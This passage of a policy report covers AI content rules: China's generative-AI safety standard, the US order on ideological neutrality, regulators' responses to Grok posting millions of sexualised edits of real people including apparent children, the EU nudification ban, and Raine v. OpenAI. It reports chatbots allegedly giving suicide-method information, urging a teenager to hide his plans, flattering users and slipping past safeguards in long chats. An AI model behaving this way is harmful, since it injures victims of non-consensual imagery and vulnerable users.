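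In June the Standardization Administration of China commissioned a standard on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It is due within 18 months and, unlike GB/T 45654, will be compulsory. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a draft standard, released in July, for grading the security risks of AI applications.

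China is also leading a proposal for an international standard on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on the proposal in November and named deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models as shared risks. It did not mention subversion or harm to the national image, presumably because other countries would not agree to include them.

### How the list compares with others

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, shows how much of the Chinese list is unique to China. The researchers read eight government documents from China, the European Union and the United States, and sixteen policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They worked by hand to avoid errors a language model might introduce, and sorted the risks they found into 314 specific categories. They grouped these into 45 broader categories, then into 16, and finally into four.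 *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) later built a safety benchmark on the same scheme.

Of the 45 categories, the Chinese and European documents each mentioned 23. The paper says that seven categories are common to all three jurisdictions, but it lists ten, including automated decisions, privacy, discrimination, misrepresentation and unfair market practices. None of the ten comes from the paper's group for violent, hateful or sexual content, harm to children and self-harm. The three governments' documents therefore overlapped on how organisations should use AI and whose rights they should respect, but not on what content a model must never produce.

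"Disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, appeared only in Chinese regulations and in the policies of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu. Their policies covered more than 90% of the categories in the Interim Measures. Other companies' policies also reflected their home countries. For example, the French company Mistral explicitly prohibited Holocaust denial.

Together, the company policies covered more risks than the government documents did. The paper warns that a longer list is not necessarily safer, since some of the Chinese headings amount to censorship. Policies can also share a heading but differ in what they list under it. Every company prohibited harassment, but none named more than six of the eleven forms the researchers distinguished.

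The study counts what policies mention and does not measure what companies enforce. Part of it is also out of date, because President Trump revoked the American document it used, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

### Socialist values and ideological neutrality

In July 2025, Trump signed his own order on AI outputs, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

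The American order is much narrower than China's rules, which apply to any service for the public. A developer that ignores the order can lose federal contracts but can still sell the same model to everyone else. Still, both governments let officials decide which ideas are acceptable, and neither "dogma" nor "harming the national image" has a clear boundary. The American order also calls for neutrality but is hard to apply neutrally, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma.

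One set of answers could not satisfy both the Chinese and US governments. Suppose a user asks whether Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. They did, and the US truth-seeking principle requires the model to say so. A Chinese grader would almost certainly mark that answer as harming the national image. Refusing or changing the subject would avoid that problem but violate the US principle. Most requests, such as help with tax forms, raise no such conflict.

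One underlying model could more plausibly satisfy both, with different instructions in each country. In China, the 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, which a system prompt changes and a filter on its answers does not. The training data is a harder obstacle. The Chinese standard bars any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of 29 of the 31 risks. A model trained on the remaining sources may lack the information about 1989 that it would need to answer an American official truthfully, so a company that wanted both markets would do better to train two models.

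### Whether a written list is worth having

A written list lets a small developer find out what the state expects without hiring lawyers to predict a court's view, and show afterwards that it did what was required. A regulator can also measure failures by putting the same questions to several models and comparing the scores. The Chinese standard calls for a new assessment after every important update. If xAI had run a comparable test on Grok's new instructions before deploying them in July 2025, questions about ethnic hatred would probably have revealed the problem before the public saw it. But the rule might not have helped if a few new lines in a system prompt do not count as an important update.

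The list is less definite than it looks. Four of the 31 headings are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations". Under others, such as harming the national image, the grader has to decide what counts. Two honest graders could disagree about a paragraph on air pollution in Hebei, and a company that wants its filing approved will side with the stricter one.

The most serious objection is that the list serves censorship. CSET's translation of a companion draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that "safety" in the draft covers physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the suppression of content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. A precise test makes this censorship more effective because every developer then knows how thoroughly to train the criticism out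 of a model.

The 2025 standard omits a passage from the 2024 document that told providers to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and for AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. None of the 31 risks mentions weapons. A grader could count instructions for a nerve agent as "other content prohibited by laws", but companies don't have to include any questions about them. A model could therefore earn a perfect score even if nobody had tested it for the misuse that most worries many other governments.

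Another country could use this method without China's political categories. It could publish its own categories, keep the paired tests of refusal, and set a separate pass mark for each serious risk and each language. It would also need testers who attack the model as a determined user would, and it should not let the company seeking to release the model write all the test questions.

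## Grok's undressing images and the duties regulators could enforce

At the end of December 2025, the chatbot Grok began undressing people in photographs when users of X asked it to, and posting the altered pictures publicly. Hardly any government defended the pictures, though governments disagreed about whether Grok may insult a president. Within three weeks, authorities in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia had objected. Yet by the autumn of 2026, neither Britain nor the European Union had decided whether X had broken the law. Each authority had to find a duty that its own law placed on X or xAI, and many of those laws dealt with spreading an image rather than making one.

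### Eleven days of pictures

X introduced the feature on 29 December. According to Newswav, it let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them in sexual positions. The victims included private citizens, film stars and children. The Daily Aus reported in *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* that Musk at first joined in, reposting pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

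On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not forbid any of the pictures. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer "edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). X also geoblocked the feature where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

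The best-known estimate of the scale comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats that figure, although it is far more exact than an estimate from a sample can be.

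CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, including underwear and swimwear as well as sexual positions and bodily fluids. It did not examine the original photos or prompts, or try to establish consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A woman who asked Grok to show her in a swimsuit would count the same as a woman whom a stranger had undressed. The three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number of victims or crimes could be much lower.

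The figure for children is less certain still. About 100 images in the sample were sexualised and appeared to show a child, from which CCDH estimated a total of 23,338. With so few such images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for misjudged ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates CCDH's finding, because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and an image can meet CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one. Even the low end of the range would mean more than 1,700 such images a day.

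A separate count by the New York Times (2026) covered nine days and only images of women. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery. Both counts came out in the millions despite using different definitions, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

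### Blocks, notices and investigations

The quickest remedy was to block access to Grok. Indonesia was the first country to do so, on 10 January, and it also summoned X's executives. Malaysia followed a day later and, as Hendrix and Jahangir record, said publicly that it would restrict access until X and xAI had put effective safeguards in place, especially against content involving women and children. It offered to talk to the companies subject to "demonstrable compliance with Malaysian law". Malaysia restored access later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had described new safeguards.

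A block puts pressure on a company within a day and doesn't require anyone to establish what went wrong. It also cuts off everyone who was using the chatbot for something else. A government that lifts the block because the company promised safeguards still has to find out whether they work.

India sent X a notice in early January and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done to stop Grok producing obscene material. The notice accused X of neglecting its due diligence duties. A platform that neglects these duties can lose its protection from liability for what users post. X replied, but by 8 January the Indian government was "not fully satisfied" and wanted the corrective measures set out step by step.

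Britain and the EU instead began to investigate how X manages risk. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue under the Online Safety Act. X had to assess the risk of illegal content and update that assessment before making any significant change to its service. It also had to take appropriate steps to keep people in Britain from seeing intimate images made without consent, and to remove illegal content swiftly once it knew about it. Ofcom judges whether platforms' systems are good enough, rather than ordering them to take down particular posts. This takes months, as Ofcom requests information, issues a provisional decision and gives the company a chance to reply.

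The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

French prosecutors treated the images as a possible crime. After two members of parliament complained on 2 January, they added the images to an inquiry into X that already covered Grok's denial of the Holocaust. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, took part in the French police search of X's Paris office in February. Prosecutors also suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* article that Vergnolle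 cites. No court has tested that suspicion, but it bears on intent, which matters far more in a criminal case than in Ofcom's.

No American federal regulator had responded officially by the middle of January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter demands that a company stop conduct the sender considers illegal. It imposes no penalty, but the sender may sue if the company ignores it.

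In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued, accusing SpaceX, X and the companies behind Grok of presenting the tool as safe when it was not, Libnanews reports. The claim was shrewd because American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and a case about a company's assurances to its customers may not require them to. The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on its services.

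| Authority | Legal instrument | Aimed at | Heaviest consequence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Government power to block online services | Grok | Loss of access to the country |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | X, xAI and individual users | Loss of access, and legal action |
| India | Information Technology Act 2000 and rules of 2021 | X | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
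| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | X | Fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court order blocking the site |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | X | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| France | Criminal law | X, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino | Two years in prison and a €60,000 fine for this offence |
| California | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter | xAI | Lawsuit by the state |

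### The same picture in a separate app

Grok is also available outside X, through its own app and website, where a user can request the same picture and be the only person who sees it. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate this standalone service for creating illegal images because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

The Act covers three kinds of service: those where users encounter one another's content, search engines, and publishers of pornography. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that when Grok posts a picture on X, or a user shares one there, the law treats it like a photograph a person posted. The Act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the internet and with no way to share it with other users.

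Pornographic pictures are an exception, but the duty that applies to them is to keep children from seeing them. Suppose the standalone app makes a pornographic image of a real woman without her consent and shows it only to the man who asked for it. Under this part of the Act, Ofcom can ask whether the app checked his age, but not whether it should have made the image.

Other measures have since covered part of this gap. On 6 February 2026 it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. Sharing such an image was already illegal. The new offence applies in private apps as well as on X, but it is aimed at the person making the request.

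Regulators can act against the company under data protection law, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law in Britain, opened an investigation into whether X and xAI processed people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

Ofcom also obtained changes that it could not have ordered. In an update that Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026, Ofcom said that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had blocked people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing attire. The company later stopped users with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with the app's image generator, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with them. The company could reverse these improvements where the Act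 imposes no duty, and Ofcom would then have to persuade it again. Ofcom said in February that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

The case against X has moved more slowly. By October Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had complied. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on handling complaints. If it thinks X has failed in these duties, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before the final one.

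### What the January restrictions achieved

X's new limits on Grok did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), a bdnews24 report. A model usually cannot know whether the person in a photograph consented, but here users had supplied that information and the safeguard still failed to apply a clear rule.

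Geoblocking also fails to protect some victims, because it depends on the user's location and an undressed picture harms the person in it wherever other people can see it. A user in a country that permits such pictures could upload a photograph of a woman in Manchester, and the block would not protect her. X cannot easily apply the law of her country instead, because it usually has no way to know where the woman in a photograph lives. Geoblocking works better when a country bans an insult to its president, since X can largely satisfy that country's law by withholding the post from readers there.

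A promise to block the feature where it is illegal also leaves X to decide where that is, and the law changes. For example, a man in Britain who had an undressed picture of an adult made and kept it to himself would have committed the new offence only from 6 February onward. Ofcom has not asked X to apply British law worldwide. In a statement carried by NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, it pointed out that platforms can protect people in Britain while users elsewhere continue to see the same content. That is a sensible limit on a regulator's reach, but it only partly protects the victims of this kind of image.

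A worldwide ban on undressing real people in images without their consent would avoid both problems. Unlike a worldwide ban on insulting leaders, it would restrict very little legitimate speech. It would block some harmless uses, such as trying on swimwear from an online shop, unless the company could reliably confirm that the customer was the person in the photograph.

### The person who asks and the company that answers

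X put the responsibility on its users. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that X said it removed illegal content and suspended offending accounts, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also said that users were responsible rather than X, which put him at odds with his colleagues in government. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images.

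There is a reasonable argument for holding the user responsible. The user chooses the photograph, types the request and is often the only party who knows that the subject has not agreed. Similarly, nobody prosecutes a camera maker for a voyeur's pictures. If the law punished only the provider, people who deliberately humiliate a classmate or a former partner could go unpunished.

Unlike a camera, Grok produced naked pictures of clothed people on request and then published them. In the first days of January, users had little need to get round safeguards because simple requests were enough. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Police forces could not investigate the users responsible for even a small fraction of three million pictures, and many of those users were anonymous or abroad. xAI could have stopped most of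 the pictures by changing one product.

Governments can hold both users and providers responsible. Malaysia first announced that it would investigate X's users, and within days said it would also take legal action against X and xAI. British law now makes it a crime to request an undressing image and requires X to manage the risk. It is harder to say how much a provider must do before it is no longer at fault for a determined user's misuse, but the EU's new ban contains an answer.

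### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Parliament announced in mid-January, during the Grok scandal, that it would push for a ban on "nudifier" apps, and its committees backed one in March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026.

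The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or material showing such a person in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, except where national law allows someone to make it, for example in a police investigation or a test of safeguards.

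A provider does not break the law merely because its system could produce such an image. One of two conditions must also hold:

- Making this material is the intended purpose of the system, as it is for an app that advertises undressing.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" even if nobody substantially alters the system, and the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

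A general image generator such as Grok's would come under the second condition. The recitals, which explain how to read the articles, list refusal training, classifiers and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Under the recitals, a provider should match the state of the art and allow for reasonably foreseeable ways around its safeguards. A company therefore can't escape liability just by showing that somebody used a jailbreak, if the jailbreak was predictable and easy. The law firm William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone (*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

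The ban also covers people who use a system to make such material, but an older clause of the AI Act exempts purely personal use by individuals. If a man at home uses AI to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, the case remains a matter for national criminal law.

The recitals define intimate parts narrowly, as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity. A picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini therefore seems to be outside the ban, as does an unknown but possibly large share of the three million images that CCDH counted. On this point the restriction that X announced in January goes further than the EU's law. The narrow definition protects swimwear shops and medical applications and makes the ban easier to defend as a limit on free expression,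 though it may not satisfy a woman whose clothes a stranger has replaced with a bikini.

Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission used its older powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so for now providers have to infer from the recitals what counts as an adequate safeguard.

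### Whether a new law was needed

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued while the ban was under debate that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the ban through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a "lacuna in the law". The campaign group AlgorithmWatch points out in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that the Digital Services Act deals mainly with how platforms spread such pictures, and calls for a ban on the tools that make them.

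McNamara and AlgorithmWatch are right about the apps. A law about platforms barely covers an app that undresses a photograph and returns it privately to one user, because the app spreads nothing on a platform. Similarly, British law barely covered standalone Grok. But the EU already had a suitable law for Grok on X, the Digital Services Act, which requires X to assess risks that include illegal content and harm to children.

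X's handling of that duty is the best evidence that enforcement was missing. By Vergnolle's account, X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them mentions Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have included it in either case. The fact that another company develops Grok would be a weak defence, because X's users asked for the pictures on X and the pictures appeared there as posts.

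The reports did assess child sexual abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk, and rated the material's spread a "low risk item". The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. That approach does not cover a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else has uploaded.

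A company that assesses itself chooses which products to examine and how to rate them. Outsiders can challenge an inaccurate rating, but they may not notice that the report omits a product, and X has an obvious reason to leave out a feature it is promoting. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing the products a platform must cover and rejecting any report that omits one. It could have done this before December 2025 without a new law and without having to judge any images.

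In the ten months between the Commission opening its investigation of Grok and the ban taking effect, the EU wrote, passed and began to apply new legislation, but the Commission imposed no fine over the images. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, by December 2026 the Commission had fined only X, in a case that came before the scandal, and the online shop Temu under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is the best approach when the existing ones are so little used, and she notes that the American government is pressing the EU to enforce them less.

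Under the new ban, the Commission will still depend on X's own reports. The recitals make a very large platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for an AI system built into that platform. The AI Office can still investigate and punish a breach of the ban, but for Grok on X the Commission would start with X's risk assessment, and X has left Grok out of these assessments three times.

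## Suicide, self-harm and harm that builds over a long conversation

A conversation that runs for months is harder for a regulator to judge than one of Grok's undressing pictures, because every reply may look kind while the conversation as a whole leaves someone worse off. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They blame ChatGPT for his death.

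### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI answers

The family's account of the conversations is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, wrote to win a lawsuit. No court has yet decided whether the account is true.

According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his anxiety and his sense that life had no meaning. ChatGPT replied with sympathy and more questions. By March 2025 he was spending almost four hours a day with it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a note for his parents.

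Any of those replies would be wrong on its own, but much of what the family describes would be acceptable in a single reply, such as telling a lonely teenager that his feelings make sense. The Raines object that ChatGPT kept doing this, at any hour, until it had displaced the people who could have helped him.

A later suit depends even more on gradual influence. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that ChatGPT steered him over three months from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism. No sensible rule would forbid a chatbot to explain Nietzsche to a teenager, but the parents also allege harmful replies about suicide itself.

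The Raines blame OpenAI's design choices, including a memory that stored personal details by default, human-like expressions of empathy, and flattery. They also say OpenAI relaxed its rules twice. ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, although the timing alone doesn't show that the new rule caused the increase. OpenAI, by contrast, says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy.

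OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company's answer attributes the death to his "improper use" of the product and notes that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. The company also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. According to TechYes, OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence seems hard to apply to text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

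The argument from the terms of use seems weak too. A company should expect distressed teenagers to confide in a sympathetic chatbot, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. Causation is a more serious problem for the family, because a jury would have to separate the chatbot's effect from that of everything else in his life. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

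The case has moved slowly. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined the Raines' suit and eleven others into a single proceeding, which paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported combining the suits, and the Raines had opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October, including the Habibs', and expect them to join the proceeding.

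### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when somebody first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

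Training probably explains much of this. Developers have mostly used short examples to teach models to refuse, with the harmful request at or near the start, so the training included few requests that follow 500 friendly messages. A model also computes each reply from all the text it is given, so a long run of warm, agreeable replies makes another one more likely. The sentence that should have changed its behaviour may be a tiny part of that text, or may be missing because the user wrote it in a different chat.

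Testing had the same gap. The complaint infers from an OpenAI safety report that the company had tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on multi-turn conversations. The later test was also harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the perfect score on single questions was a poor predictor of how the model would behave in longer conversations.

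A longer conversation carries more risk even if the model's replies don't get worse as it goes on. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, a user who receives 300 replies has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply.

A classifier that scores messages one at a time can also miss the pattern. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 in April, but nothing stopped the conversations. Detecting such a rise automatically is much easier than deciding what the company should do next.

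### Refusing, referring, listening or telling a parent

Refusals are easy to specify and test. The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and ask why it treated suicide less strictly. Thubron reports that after the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. But a refusal can turn away someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time, and who may then try a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Clinicians generally ask directly about suicide instead, since research has found little sign that asking gives anyone the idea.

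Some questions about suicide are harmless, such as a student's question about national statistics. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tested whether chatbots distinguish such questions from risky ones. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how risky it would be to answer them, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the riskiest group. ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the safest group but were inconsistent on the questions in between, while Gemini often declined even basic factual questions. The study did not test what happens after weeks of conversation. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and a Stanford psychiatry lab found in November 2025 that leading chatbots handled explicit statements fairly well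 in short exchanges but often missed warning signs that testers had spread over a longer conversation.

Giving a crisis number takes almost no effort and connects the user with a trained person if they call. Repeating the number does little for a user who has already ignored it many times. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. If so, the referrals worked as designed but were not enough.

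A chatbot can instead keep listening while declining to help with any plan. OpenAI told its model to stay in the conversation without reinforcing what the user said, which the complaint calls contradictory. Crisis counsellors manage to do both, but they can also send for help, and their calls end. A chatbot is available all night and may make it easier for a user to avoid telling anyone else.

Alerting a parent brings in someone who can act. The Habibs say that their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that ChatGPT never warned them. The parental controls that OpenAI has offered since September 2025 include safety notifications about teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a similar feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. These alerts work only if someone has set them up. A teenager who expects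 an alert may stop confiding, and for some teenagers the parents are the source of the distress.

In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. In lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, it has denied having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

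The four responses can be combined, and the right combination depends on the user's age and how immediate the danger seems. Telling the parents of a 15-year-old who has described a plan seems justified despite the drawbacks. The case for telling someone is much weaker when an adult mentions dark thoughts from years ago. Clinicians don't fully agree on individual cases. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether its models' replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

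### How often OpenAI's models meet its own standard

That level of agreement comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025 after retraining its default model with the help of more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so if the share has stayed the same, about 1.35 million people have such conversations each week.

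OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count and that small changes in method can greatly alter the estimate. The figure also does not measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

Because this proportion is so small, it would be difficult to alert parents automatically. Suppose 0.15% of teenage users show these signs in a week, and a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million teenagers, it would correctly alert the parents of 1,350 and mistakenly alert the parents of 9,985, or about seven mistaken alerts for every correct one. A human reviewer could catch many of the mistakes before alerts went out, but would have to read many teenagers' private conversations.

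To measure the retraining, OpenAI defined good and bad replies and used software to grade the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The previous version of GPT-5 met the standard 77% of the time and the new one 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so ordinary users should see failures much less often. It estimated that substandard replies fell by 65% in real traffic but did not publish the rate itself. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 630 difficult cases found 52% fewer undesired answers.

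The improvement is probably real, since automated tests, clinicians' ratings and data from real traffic all show it. But OpenAI wrote the guide to good replies, chose the cases and reported the results. The 91% measures agreement with that guide, and a clinician might reasonably disagree with it.

The results for long conversations are harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means the score rose by half, the earlier score was at most 67%, so the May test must have been much harder than the October one or have measured something different. OpenAI did not give the before and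 after scores, so readers cannot tell whether the model now succeeds 60% of the time or 99%.

The May update also addressed warning signs that are spread over separate chats. A model now writes short factual notes about serious safety concerns, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. With these notes, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That is fairly good, but a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal in a later chat.

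### What the new laws require

Since late 2025, several governments have passed rules for companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. The American laws mostly require companies to have a procedure, but let the companies decide what the chatbots say.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires each chatbot to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also remind users that it is not human at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The same duties apply to users of all ages. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

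California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It requires a company to have a protocol for "preventing the production" of content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

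The New York protocol's wording about detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts fits a chatbot that keeps talking with the user. California's wording about preventing content could lead a cautious company to end the conversation, even where a clinician would continue it.

In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's also bans techniques that manipulate minors into staying attached to a chatbot, such as excessive praise or encouragement to keep secrets from their parents. Of all these provisions, this ban comes closest to addressing the pattern that the Raines describe. In Australia, industry codes enforced by the online safety regulator have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. They focus on keeping harmful material from children.

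| Rules | Limits on particular outputs | Required procedure | Role of age |
|---|---|---|---|
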